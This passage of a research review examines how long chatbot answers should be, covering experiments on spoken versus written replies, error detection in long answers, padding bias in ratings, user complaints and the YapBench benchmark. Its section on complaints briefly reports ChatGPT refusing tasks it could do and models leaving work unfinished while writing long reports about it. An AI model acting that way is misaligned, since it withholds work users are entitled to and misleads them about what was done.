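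On a scale from 0 to 2, the answers scored 1.95 for helpfulness whether people read or heard them. The score for suitable length was 1.70 in text and 1.44 in speech. Answers that were too short or too long were marked down equally, but 90% of the lower scores were for answers that were too long. Listeners also found the answers slightly harder to understand. Because the wording was the same in both versions, the lower length score in speech is due to hearing the answers rather than to the kind of question.

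Cho and colleagues then gave GPT-4 instructions, based on advice for radio writers, to keep its answers compact and to give only the first three to five steps of a long procedure before asking whether to go on. Listeners liked the new answers as much as the originals or more in 88.3% of comparisons. The instructions also called for simpler words and no lists, so brevity explains only part of the improvement.

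People also use longer text better when they can see it. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to accept or reject a system's answers to factual questions. Half the answers were wrong. Workers earned a bonus for accepting a right answer and lost money for accepting a wrong one. Some saw or heard one supporting sentence from Wikipedia, and others saw or heard a whole passage. Each group had 75 workers, who each judged answers to 40 questions.

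Listeners judged the answers most accurately after a single sentence, which took about 15 seconds to hear. Readers did better with the longer passage, which would have taken 30 to 40 seconds to hear. The same passage worked significantly better on a screen than aloud. The best length therefore depends on the device even when it is measured by people's performance rather than their preference. Within one medium, an intermediate length can also work best. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) describes an experiment in which medium-length explanations helped people catch faulty AI reasoning better than shorter or longer ones did.

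Some current assistants give much shorter answers by voice than in text. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) compared 30 voice and 30 text replies from each of four assistants. Claude's median reply had 76 words by voice and 217 in text, and Gemini's and Grok's voice replies were about a ninth as long as their text replies. GPT's were about the same length in both, at 113 and 118 words. These figures describe the products' behavior, not their users' preferences, but they show that developers disagree widely about how much shorter a spoken answer should be.

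### What the reader already knows

An explanation that a beginner needs can be padding for an expert. Sekulić, Balog and Crestani (2024), in *Towards Self-Contained Answers*, tested this by adding explanations to short answers. For example, to the answer that the ketogenic diet was first used to treat epilepsy, they added that epilepsy is a neurological disease that causes seizures. A third version followed the original answer with an offer to say more about epilepsy. Crowdworkers imagined that they had asked the question and chose which of the three versions they would want.

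Of 621 choices, 250 went to the answer with definitions, 222 to the original and 149 to the one with the offer. The two rewritten versions together got 64% of the choices, but they would have got 67% if everyone had chosen at random, so this total doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that people clearly prefer rewritten answers. The difference between the original and the version with definitions was small enough to be chance, so on average people in this comparison were indifferent to the added length.

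Workers chose the version with a closing offer to continue less often than the original (149 times against 222). An unrequested offer adds words but no information, and people seem to have treated it that way. Workers chose among three versions at once, so this isn't quite a head-to-head comparison, but the gap is unlikely to be chance. They chose the offer slightly more often when it was a statement the reader could ignore than when it was a direct question (81 times against 68).

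The quality of the added text may also matter. When the definitions were copied from a database and put in brackets, people chose the longer version about as often as the original (119 times to 116). When a person had worked the definitions into the sentence, the longer version led by 131 to 106. That gap could still be chance, but it is in the direction one would expect. With three definitions added instead of one or two, the longer version led by 83 to 55. If length alone had put people off, the version with the most added text should have done worst.

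The workers' reasons explain the near tie. Sekulić and colleagues read 100 of them and found that 28% mentioned a better explanation and another 28% mentioned conciseness. Some workers said the terms were too specialized to leave undefined, while others complained of clutter. In an earlier part of the project, five workers rated how essential each term was for understanding an answer. Their agreement was only 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a developer can't write one list of terms that every reader needs explained.

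These results suggest that beginners would want longer answers than experts, but the researchers did not measure workers' knowledge and compare it with their choices. In the voice experiment, Haas and colleagues found no detectable link between preferred length and how much people enjoy engaging with technology, though enjoying technology is different from knowing the subject of a question. Older participants leaned slightly towards longer replies (a correlation of 0.25), but half of the participants were 23 or younger, so this is weak evidence about older people in general.

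Confused students may not need the most text, judging by records from an AI tutor. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* studied students getting programming help from GPT-4o mini in a university course. The analysis covers 1,718 cases, from 152 students, in which a student was still confused after an earlier reply. The researchers measured the tutor's next reply, which averaged 442 words, and examined what the student wrote back.

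After the shortest quarter of replies, 16.2% of students showed understanding in their next message and 20.8% were confused again. After the longest quarter, 6.1% showed understanding and 30.1% were confused again. As mentioned earlier, the odds of showing understanding were 20% lower for each extra 100 words. From the overall rate of 11.7%, that would mean a fall to about 9.6% with 100 more words.

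A small difference in how hard the problems were could produce the whole pattern. In an invented example, half the students have an easier problem, get a 300-word reply, and show understanding 14% of the time. The other half have a harder problem, get a 500-word reply, and show understanding 9.4% of the time. Even if changing the length of either reply would make no difference, a regression on length would find about 20% lower odds of showing understanding for each extra 100 words, because the longer replies went to students who were already less likely to understand.

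The measure of understanding is also imprecise. It counts students who say they understand and those who move to a new topic without showing further confusion. Some of those who move on may have given up. A long reply may also give students more to ask about, which would keep them on the same topic and lower the score without making them more confused.

Replies with an analogy, comparison or example were associated with about twice the odds of understanding, but the estimate is imprecise because only 90 of the 1,718 replies had one. To separate the effect of length from that of examples, an experiment would have to randomly assign confused students short or long explanations, with or without an example, and then test what they learned.

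### When mistakes matter

People may accept extra words that help them avoid a mistake. In the voice experiment, 44% of participants preferred the shortest response when they changed a color on the screen, but only 10% did when they set a reminder. They could see at once whether the color had changed, but if the assistant had misheard the time of a reminder, they might find out only after missing the appointment. Repeating the time takes a moment and lets the user catch the error. Haas and colleagues likewise attribute the low preference for a bare "Okay" to the lack of feedback.

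Health questions have more serious consequences. For *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Sayres, Hao and colleagues interviewed people while they asked AI systems about their own health. In one part, 11 participants compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with a version trained to ask about their circumstances. The ordinary model usually gave longer answers, which participants more often reported scanning for relevant information. People in an earlier round had seen shorter answers and more often read everything. But when interviewers asked about length, participants tended to say they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers.

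These two observations can be consistent. A reader who skims gets the reassurance of a full answer but spends time on only some of it, so extra length takes less of the reader's time than the word count suggests. People may also have answered the interviewer politely, or liked the idea of a thorough answer more than reading one.

Participants could like a long answer but, by skimming it, miss questions that would have made the next answer more relevant. Only one of ten directly answered the specially trained model's questions, compared with at least nine of ten in the earlier round. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and others thought they were rhetorical. Sayres and colleagues attribute this largely to long answers that didn't put the questions in a consistent place.

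Chatbots can also let people choose the length. In *Shorter and Simpler* (2025), 194 participants used Google Gemini on four health topics. Some could not customize the responses, some could if they wanted, and others had to. Customizing made people feel more in control, and those who felt more in control were more satisfied, found the source more credible, and were more inclined to check the facts.

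This experiment tests the value of having a choice, not whether short health answers beat long ones. The link between feeling in control and satisfaction is a correlation, because the researchers could assign the customization options but not the feeling of control. But an older search experiment described by Kaisser and colleagues supports giving people a choice. In 2004, Paek and colleagues gave 18 people search results that they could expand for more text. Eleven preferred results that expanded with a click, seven preferred ones that expanded when the mouse passed over them, and nobody preferred the standard list. A short answer that people can expand may suit them better than an answer of any fixed length.

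None of these studies compares the same kind of question at high and low stakes. The health participants might have valued long answers because health mattered to them, because the topic was unfamiliar, or because they were asking about their own lives.

### More turns instead of longer answers

A chatbot can also spread information over several replies, so a conversation can get longer while each answer gets shorter. A wish for more conversation is therefore not evidence that people want longer answers.

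In the first round of the health research, eight of ten participants preferred a system that asked questions for at least four turns before answering to one that answered immediately. In the final round, 130 people tried both the ordinary Gemini model and a version that asked specific questions about their case. Conversations averaged 4.5 turns with the questioning version and 3.7 with the ordinary model. Participants preferred the questioning version for its helpfulness and its fit to their situation, but had no clear preference about which to use in future. The two versions had different screen layouts, which may have influenced the result.

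Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?*, tested whether the value of extra turns depends on the question. They used 40 questions from Reddit. Earlier raters had thought half of them well suited to conversation, such as whether any bad situation can become a good one, and the other half less suited, such as where to watch a particular series. One GPT-4 chatbot answered immediately, and another first asked up to three, five or seven questions of its own. 24 participants then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

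| Type of question | Immediate answer | Up to 3 questions first | Up to 5 | Up to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to conversation | 3.64 | 3.44 | 3.57 | 4.33 |
| Less suited to conversation | 4.36 | 4.13 | 4.20 | 4.17 |

For topics suited to conversation, satisfaction was highest when seven questions came before the answer. This is weak evidence for the benefit the researchers see in longer conversations. Three or five questions did no better than an immediate answer, and the score for seven comes from only 12 conversations. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.041) in a study that made many comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. For other topics, extra turns brought no gain. Crowdworkers who later read the conversations saw no large differences in quality.

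Several participants said they wanted a direct answer when they were in a hurry or had a simple question, and more discussion when their situation was complicated. One wanted more back-and-forth on topics they knew little about. The same person may therefore want a short answer at one time and a long discussion at another, even on similar subjects. There is also a limit to how much back-and-forth people want, since Huang and colleagues found in pilot sessions that ten or more questions tired people out.

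Users' preferred reply length may also change as their history with a chatbot builds up. *MemUse* (2026) studied 16 users who returned to a chatbot over several sessions. When users brought up earlier topics, long, specific replies were still associated with higher satisfaction, but long, generic replies that ignored their history were associated with lower satisfaction. The evidence for this difference was strong in one version of the analysis (p = 0.001) and weak in another (p = 0.084).

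## How accurately people judge long answers

A vote shows which answer someone preferred, but not whether they noticed its mistakes. This matters more as answers get longer, because a long answer takes more work to check and can look thorough without being right. In several experiments, extra text made people more confident or led them to give higher ratings without making them better at telling good answers from bad ones. But the evidence has large gaps, and some kinds of extra text do help people catch mistakes.

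### Why mistakes are easier to miss in a long answer

A reader who checks a long answer as carefully as a short one is more likely to miss a mistake in the long one, because it usually makes more claims. In an invented example, each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. An answer with 5 claims then has about a 10% chance of containing a mistake, and an answer with 30 claims has about a 45% chance. A reader with time to check five claims can check all of the short answer but leaves 25 claims in the long one unchecked, and there is about a 40% chance that at least one of those is wrong.

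People who can't check everything rely on what they can easily see, such as fluent writing, a confident tone or the number of points covered. Hosking and colleagues' raters, for instance, agreed much less about factual errors than about refusals, which are obvious. Readers' attention may also fade, so that a mistake near the end gets less scrutiny than one near the beginning. This is plausible but less well supported, because testing it properly would mean placing the same mistake at different points in a long answer.

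Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured how well people spot factual errors in answers of a paragraph or two. GPT-4o mini wrote two answers to each of 100 factual questions, mostly in about five sentences and sometimes in about eight. The researchers then changed one to three facts, such as a name, number or date, in one answer of each pair without changing the style. Three annotators compared every pair. They called 18% of the comparisons ties and chose the more accurate answer in 76.8% of the rest.

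That is roughly 63 correct choices, 19 wrong ones and 18 ties in every 100 comparisons. If the wrong choices were guesses, about 19 of the correct ones were probably lucky guesses too. The annotators would then have recognized the altered answer only about 44 times in 100. The two answers differed little in length and style, so those features had little chance to mislead the annotators. People would probably do worse if the faulty answer were longer or better written.

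Findeis and colleagues suggest that time limits and fatigue affect human annotators, but they did not test either. They also collected no human judgments of one-sentence answers, so their results show that people often miss errors in answers of this length but not whether they would catch more in shorter ones. A simple AI judge based on GPT-4o chose correctly 81% of the time with a tool that checked facts on the web, up from 63% without it.

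Specialists have trouble judging long answers too. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from long AI-written reports on questions in their own fields. Such a report can contain hundreds of claims, and a hard claim can take hours to verify. The team hid some claims whose correct labels it already knew among the others, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly. Four fifths of the hidden claims contained a planted error, so the specialists probably missed many errors.

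In later rounds, the specialists reviewed evidence that AI agents had gathered, and their accuracy rose to 90.9%. They seem to have been much better at weighing evidence than at finding it, although seeing the same claims again may also have helped. The experiment included no short reports for comparison, and claims about specialized research are hard to check in a report of any length, so length may explain only part of the low first score.

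Spending more time on an answer may not be enough for readers to judge it more accurately. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports a correlation of only 0.099 between accuracy and time spent when people checked claims with various kinds of AI help. Extra time could still help, because people may spend longer on claims they find difficult, which could hide the benefit.

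### Whether there is a best length for catching mistakes

If long answers overload readers and very short ones give them nothing to check, people should catch the most mistakes at some length in between. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 24 people working in fields such as finance, healthcare and logistics. Each participant saw 15 items adapted from the Watson–Glaser test, a widely used measure of critical thinking. In one item, participants read a statement about freedom of speech and had to decide whether a certain assumption must be true for the statement to hold.

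For each item, participants read a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion from GPT-5, then said whether the response was correct. Eight responses were correct, and the researchers had planted errors in the other seven. The responses ranged from 42 to 150 words, with a median of 70, and the researchers divided them by word count into short, medium and long thirds. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant judged a response correctly, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

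| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| AI right | 71% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

By these figures, participants accepted 71% of the AI's correct responses and 75% of its wrong ones when the explanations were short, so they could not tell the two apart. With long explanations, they accepted 80% of the correct responses and 69% of the wrong ones. The gap was wide only with medium-length explanations, at 81% and 46%.

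The evidence for this peak is weak. The intervals for wrong responses overlap, though there could still be a real difference. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives p ≈ 0.02 when comparing medium with short responses and p ≈ 0.07 when comparing medium with long ones. The claim that extra length makes errors harder to catch depends on the second comparison, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. Both p-values may be too low, because the statistical model accounted for differences between questions but not between participants.

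A bigger problem is that the seven wrong responses were spread over three length groups, so each group had only two or three questions on average. Friedman and colleagues did not write short, medium and long explanations for the same question and assign them at random. A couple of easily spotted errors in the medium group would produce the same peak even if length made no difference.

The errors were also unusual because the researchers changed only the final conclusion and left the reasoning intact, so participants could catch an error by noticing that the conclusion did not follow. One commented that the breakdown seemed fine until "a switch at the end". Readers couldn't catch a wrong date in the middle of a history answer this way, because it would fit with the text around it. Longer responses also took longer to read, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of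 reading time or tiredness.

The long responses had at most 150 words, while the median answer on compar:IA had 691 tokens, so the experiment does not show how accurately people judge chatbot answers of several hundred words. It is better evidence of how readily people accept a wrong conclusion, which they did in most cases with both short and long explanations.

### More confidence without more accuracy

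Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues varied answer length more carefully in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). In their second experiment, 179 people each saw 40 questions with an AI model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Some groups saw multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, an older Google model, and another saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini.

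Each answer came with one of nine kinds of explanation, which combined three levels of confidence (unsure, somewhat sure or sure) with three lengths (long, short or only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is A"). The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. Across participants, the researchers showed each question about equally often with each kind of explanation, so differences in difficulty between questions can't easily explain the results, though they could in Friedman and colleagues' experiment.

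In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident when the explanations were long. Longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability with the AUC, which here is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference.

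The models' internal probabilities for their own answers distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the stated confidence matched these probabilities, participants judged the answers more accurately. A few words of doubt when the model's internal probability was low therefore helped people more than dozens of words of explanation, so the length they add is useful.

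These participants had little chance of using the explanations to check the answers. Most lacked specialized knowledge of the multiple-choice subjects, and the researchers told those answering trivia questions not to look anything up. In the question-answering experiment by González and colleagues, readers judged answers more accurately with a full Wikipedia passage than with one sentence. The passage gave them evidence from outside the system, whereas a model's explanation of its own answer may not. This difference could explain why extra text helped in one experiment but not the other.

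*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that a Mistral model's wrong answers tended to be longer than its correct ones, so length can mislead readers about whether an answer is right. One possible reason is that a model adds details to make a mistaken answer seem coherent. The evidence is limited, because an AI judge decided which answers were wrong and current models may behave differently.

### Padding several hundred words long

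*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that used much longer texts and came close to isolating the effect of padding. The researchers took ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and made a longer but no more informative version of each. They repeated the reviewer's summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out answers the reviewer had already given in multiple-choice form. The average length rose from 268 to 755 words.

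The researchers randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers to rate either the original or a padded version of a review, without telling them that the experiment was about length. The padded reviews scored 0.56 higher on average on a seven-point scale. Ratings for covering everything a review should cover rose the most of any criterion, by 0.83 on a five-point scale. These readers mistook repetition for thoroughness, since the padding added no new points.

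This is strong evidence that padding can raise ratings, but the effect may not be the same size for chatbots. Each evaluator saw only one version of a review. With both versions side by side, a reader could more easily notice the repetition and see that the shorter text made the same points. People may also take a long review as a sign that a colleague worked hard on it, which makes less sense for a chatbot that can produce 500 extra words in seconds. Evaluators were also grading someone else's work, so they may have cared less about the reading time than a person who just wanted an answer.

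### What experts reward

Lawyers also tend to favor length, judging by a follow-up experiment in *JudgmentBench*. The original pairs were legal documents that an AI model had written to different standards, and the better one was nearly always longer. For the follow-up, the researchers kept each "excellent" document and had the model rewrite the weaker one to roughly reverse the difference in length. If the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the target for the new version was 1,300.

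Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of these new pairs. They had chosen the excellent document in 70.3% of the original comparisons, but now chose it in 43.7%. The drop of 26.7 percentage points has a wide 95% interval, from 11.3 to 41.1.

The researchers split the original advantage into a part that goes with length, L, and a part that does not, Q. If the reversal changes only the sign of the length part, then

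0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L and 0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L.

Solving these gives L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0. About 66% of the excellent documents' original advantage over chance was therefore associated with their length. Under the model, lawyers would choose the excellent document 57% of the time if both documents were the same length.

Some of that 66% of the advantage may not have been bias, because the longer rewrites may have contained more useful analysis, and the lawyers may have been right to prefer some of them. The researchers had also asked the model for "excellent" documents, but nobody had established that every one was better. A cleaner test would add repetition to the weaker document, as Goldberg and colleagues did, instead of using the model to write a new one.

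Two details suggest that the lawyers relied partly on a quick impression. In the original comparisons, they were not detectably more likely to choose the better document when the difference in length was larger. They may have noticed which document was longer without paying much attention to how much longer it was. They also spent a median of only 1.92 minutes on each comparison, enough to read about 460 words at 240 words a minute, while in half of the comparisons the documents differed by about 600 words or more. Each lawyer saw the same document in two comparisons, which saved some reading, but many must have skimmed.

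In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) studied a larger set of expert votes, in which more than 700 clinicians made 26,804 comparisons of AI answers to clinical questions. The preferred answers were systematically longer than the rejected ones. The researchers argue that preference is a poor guide to safety, and found high failure rates among some popular models. However, the models did not all answer the same questions, and some had to interpret heart traces while others handled only text, so the ranking of models is weak evidence for this argument.

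A better test uses the 5,168 votes in which the clinician also rated both answers on safety and accuracy. The next table compares the chosen answers with the rejected ones.

| Rating | Chosen answer better | Same | Chosen answer worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids harmful advice | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accurate | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

Clinicians rarely chose an answer they considered less safe or less accurate. When they rated two answers differently on safety, they chose the one they had rated safer about 93% of the time. Many pairs tied on safety, so clinicians often chose for some other reason, but it is reasonable to choose the clearer of two equally safe answers.

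The same clinician gave both the vote and the safety scores, which is an important weakness in these ratings. Someone impressed by a thorough-looking answer might prefer it and also overrate its safety, so the two judgments would agree even if both were mistaken. Measuring how often this happens would require safety ratings from other clinicians who had not seen the votes, or a record of known errors in the answers.

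Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict the votes from different sets of features. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted them slightly better than accuracy and safety did (a fit of 0.588 against 0.551 on the same scale). The researchers call the first group "surface" features, but a medical answer that leaves out a warning sign is both less complete and less safe. Using all the features raised the fit only to 0.731, so the two groups overlap heavily, and we can't tell from this result how much clinicians rewarded length for its own sake.

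Clinicians' votes may become less informative about accuracy as answers get longer. Models that clinicians preferred tended to have higher accuracy ratings among the shorter answers, with a correlation of 0.62, but the correlation was only 0.01 among the longer ones. Accuracy failures were also about twice as common among the longer answers (49.6% against 24.1%). But harder cases may have called for longer answers, and correlations across about a dozen models are imprecise, so length may not be the cause of either difference.

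### Why poorer judgment can favor longer answers

People who judge long answers poorly may still prefer them. If they miss a mistake, they have no reason to mark the answer down for it. If they also take length as a sign of thoroughness, their ratings can keep rising with length after the extra text has stopped helping them.

A small change to the benefit-and-cost formula described earlier shows how this might work. Suppose readers give an answer p points of credit for every word, whether or not the word tells them anything. Their rating is then

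V(L) = B(1 − exp(−L/k)) − (c − p)L,

and the length they rate highest is k ln(B/((c − p)k)), as long as p is smaller than the reading cost c. With B = 10 and c = 0.02 as before, and an invented p of 0.01, the highest-rated explanation has about 285 words instead of 181. Its real value to the reader falls from 3.4 to 2.8. For the simple fact, the highest-rated length rises only from 39 words to 46, and the real value barely changes.

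If p equals c, ratings level off but never fall, even though each extra word still takes the reader time to read. If p is larger than c, ratings keep rising. This seems to have been the case for Goldberg and colleagues' evaluators, who gave higher scores to answers when hundreds of useless words were added.

This is one possible reason why longer answers still had a small advantage in the long half of the compar:IA votes. Those answers may also have been better. The votes alone don't show which explanation is right, because the longer answer would win in either case.

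The distortion is probably smallest for simple questions, where readers can see that the extra text isn't needed. Kaisser and colleagues' judges readily rated a whole article lower when a phrase was enough. Ratings therefore likely reflect preferred length better for a quick fact than for a legal analysis or a medical explanation, where readers find it hardest to tell padding from substance and a longer answer is more likely to be worth reading.

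## Public complaints about long answers and measurements of excess length

People who complain about a chatbot have often used it for their own work for weeks, so their complaints can reveal annoyances that a vote between two answers misses. Many users say that chatbots write too much, but others say, sometimes in the same week, that they write too little. Complaints can't show which view is more common, but researchers have measured how much longer answers to simple requests are than they need to be.

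### What people dislike about long answers

In a typical complaint, someone asks a technical question that two sentences could answer. The reply contains the right answer, but nearly everything else in it is padding for that person: background they already knew, repeated facts, code they didn't ask for and an offer to do something else.

In *Verbose responses need a /v switch not default as it is*, a user on OpenAI's developer forum asked for ChatGPT to give long answers only on request, just as some command-line programs print extra detail only when the user adds a "v". The post mentions X, so it was written after Twitter changed its name in 2023. Another user suggested custom instructions and tested them by asking how many teeth a hippopotamus has. Without them, ChatGPT gave a range of 36 to 40, explained what the different teeth are for and added that the number varies. With instructions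 to be brief, it gave one sentence and a range of 40 to 44. The two ranges can't both be right, so asking for brevity had changed the content as well as removing the padding. The original poster agreed that instructions help but still wanted short answers by default because they were tired of typing "briefly".

Long answers can also hide their main point. *Feature Request* (2026), posted on the same forum on May 31, asks for outlines that readers can expand, because conclusions get lost in dense explanations and people then have to ask for a summary. The post treats the information as valuable, so shortening the answers alone would not have solved the problem.

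In August 2026, many complaints were about Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model. On August 20, The Daily Claude (2026), an unofficial newsletter that summarizes Reddit discussions, described three threads from the previous 24 hours about padded, hard-to-read answers. One developer had tried different style settings and written instructions, then paused all their side projects rather than read the output. A week later, The Daily Claude (2026) covered a thread that drew 903 upvotes and 246 comments in nine hours. People objected to excited introductions before a single command and to 20-line code comments that made a one-line point. Several had gone back to the older Opus 4.6.

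Users also complained that answers were hard to understand or irrelevant. One experienced developer said that Opus 5's sentences barely made sense. The AI Downside's *‘It Answers in Poetry Now’* (2026), a blog post that collects Reddit comments, quotes someone who had to look up words in the newest Claude models' answers. A shorter answer could be just as hard to follow, or harder if it packed the same jargon into fewer words. The post also quotes a Gemini user who found that sometimes only one point in six was valid or relevant. It includes comments from users who disagreed, and warns that people often claim a model has got worse without running a controlled test.

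### Complaints about short answers

In the winter of 2023 to 2024, many users complained that ChatGPT had become "lazy", saying that it ignored requests or refused tasks it could do (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT 'should now be much less lazy!'*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied in December that the company had not updated the model since November 11 and had not intended any such change. In February 2024, he announced an update that was supposed to fix the problem.

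A developer, Rob Lynch, reported that ChatGPT gave shorter replies when told the month was December rather than May. Lynch suggested that the model might be imitating people who slow down for the holidays. This could explain shorter replies but not why a model would refuse a task, and the finding comes from one person's test.

The complaint "lazy" covers both unfinished work and brief explanations. Someone who asks for a complete program and gets half of it is missing something they requested, but may not want longer answers in general. During the same winter, other users got longer answers than they wanted. Some asked for a short summary and got an essay, and one asked for three or four sentences and got ten.

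The complaints about GPT-5 in August 2025 were more directly about length. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025) reports that many users found its answers shorter and less engaging than before, even for simple questions, and that some suspected OpenAI of saving money. People also complained about slower replies and tighter usage limits, and many missed the conversational style of GPT-4o, the previous model. OpenAI promised a warmer tone and made GPT-4o available again to paying users.

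These users may have wanted friendliness more than information. Friendly remarks make an answer longer, but someone who enjoys them would not call them padding. A person who treats the chatbot as company can therefore prefer a longer answer to a simple question, even if the extra words contain no facts.

Users can also make both complaints at once. The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026), published two days after the same blog's collection of complaints about wordy models, quotes Perplexity users who objected to shorter, thinner answers and mentions people who found Claude terse. In *Focus is the Main Feature*, a developer sums up the common complaints about Opus 5 as "lazy, sloppy, and verbose". A single reply can be all three, for example when a model leaves a task unfinished and writes a long report about what it did.

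### Why complaints don't show what most users want

The number of complaints depends on how many people hold a view and how likely they are to post about it. In an invented example, 10% of a million users want shorter answers and 40% want longer ones. If 1 in 1,000 of the first group and 1 in 10,000 of the second post a complaint, there will be 100 posts asking for shorter answers and 40 asking for longer ones, even though the second group is four times as large.

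People are also more likely to complain about a change than about something they are used to. GPT-5's users compared it with GPT-4o, so their complaints show that some of them disliked the change, but not that GPT-4o's length was ideal or that they would have asked for longer answers if they had started with GPT-5. Reddit's programming forums also attract developers, who read far more chatbot output than most people do.

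Sales don't show whether users like how a model writes either, because a company can keep paying for a model whose writing its employees dislike. The issue of The Daily Claude that described the three threads about Opus 5 also covered a popular post claiming that Anthropic had about twice OpenAI's revenue. The newsletter pointed out that revenue mostly reflects business contracts, while the forums reflect developers' daily experience.

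Feedback buttons inside a chatbot reach a wider group, but few people press them. In their study of waiting times on compar:IA, Chen and colleagues found that only 3.5% of 11,699 answers received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The site also lets voters attach labels to answers. In one set of 1,005 votes, voters used "complete" in 19.5% and "superficial" in 9.8%. None of the seven labels in the results describes an answer as too long, so voters could not easily report excess length.

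A survey would give a better estimate if it asked a random sample of users whether recent answers had been too short, too long or about right for each kind of request. No published survey seems to do this. The nearest substitute is the written comments in PRISM. Chen and colleagues found that more participants praised detail (32%) than brevity (12%), but the participants were reading brief answers from 2023.

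### How YapBench measures excess length

YapBench, a benchmark that Borisov and colleagues published in January 2026, measures the answers themselves, so its results don't depend on who complains. Its 304 English prompts each need only a short answer. In 60 of them the user's meaning is unclear, as when the whole message is "help" or "42", and a good reply would be a brief question or acknowledgment. Another 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code or one command.

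The researchers wrote a reference answer for each prompt and shortened it until removing anything more would have made it wrong or unclear. When reviewers kept disagreeing about the shortest sufficient answer, the researchers rewrote or dropped the prompt. The benchmark therefore covers only clear cases. It can't measure how often people ask such questions, or how much padding chatbots add to requests that need a fuller answer.

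If a model's answer has L characters and the reference has B, the answer's score is

max(0, L − B).

The reference answer for the freezing point of water in Celsius is "0", which is one character. An answer that also gives the temperature in Fahrenheit and explains how pressure and impurities affect it has 147 characters, so it scores 146. The overall score is the average of the median scores for the three kinds of prompt. Lower scores mean less excess text.

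The next table gives the median excess in characters for some of the 76 entries. A few of the 76 are the same model with reasoning switched on or off, but none of the entries shown had a separate reasoning setting switched on.

| Model | Unclear message | Simple fact | One line of code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 50 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 218 | 51 | 23 | 97 |
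| GPT-5 | 273 | 9 | 21 | 101 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 49 | 396 | 167 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 335 | 87 | 257 | 226 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 284 | 130 | 442 | 285 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 235 | 303 | 741 | 426 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

At about six characters per word, Claude Opus 4.5 typically added only eight or nine words to a simple fact, roughly enough to turn a name into a full sentence. GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, added about 160 words. Of the 76 entries, 29 added fewer than 100 characters. The complaint that chatbots answer simple questions with an essay was therefore true of some models, but not of the typical answers from several leading ones.

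Many models added much more text when the request was unclear. When the message was just "42", Gemini 3 Flash listed the number's significance in fiction, chemistry, sport and computing. Requests for code also produced long explanations. When asked for the command that shows a Git project's status, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it and then added sample output and several variations.

A model that is brief with one kind of request may not be brief with another. GPT-5 had the lowest excess length of all 76 entries on questions about simple facts, but its replies to unclear messages had about 45 excess words. An overall score does not show such differences, and neither does a pooled length weight.

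Users complained that GPT-5, which scored low on YapBench, answered too briefly. It added fewer characters than GPT-4o to simple facts (9 instead of 49) and to one-line code (21 instead of 396). The version that developers use may behave differently from the one in ChatGPT, so the match with the complaints is uncertain. Still, a model can come close to YapBench's ideal on simple facts and leave some users dissatisfied.

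YapBench measures how much text a model adds, but not whether readers want it. When asked about the world's largest desert, Gemini 3 Pro answered Antarctica and explained that a desert is a place with little rain or snow. The benchmark counts this explanation as excess, but a reader who expected the Sahara might think the bare answer was wrong. Gemini also listed the three largest deserts, which is harder to justify.

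Other additions make an answer worse. When asked for the smallest planet, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury and gave its diameter as 4,879 km. It then added that Pluto is larger in diameter, at 2,377 km, which contradicts its own figures. A one-word reply would have avoided the mistake.

The scoring also favors answers that are too short. An answer shorter than the reference gets a perfect score of zero, even if it is a single wrong word. The researchers did not check whether answers were correct because they considered the factual and coding questions easy for any modern model. They plan to add prompts that need detailed answers, which would help show whether a model is adapting to the request or is simply terse.

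Borisov and colleagues also tested the models without the standing instructions that companies usually add in their own apps, so people using those apps may see longer or shorter answers than the table suggests.

### Whether newer models write more

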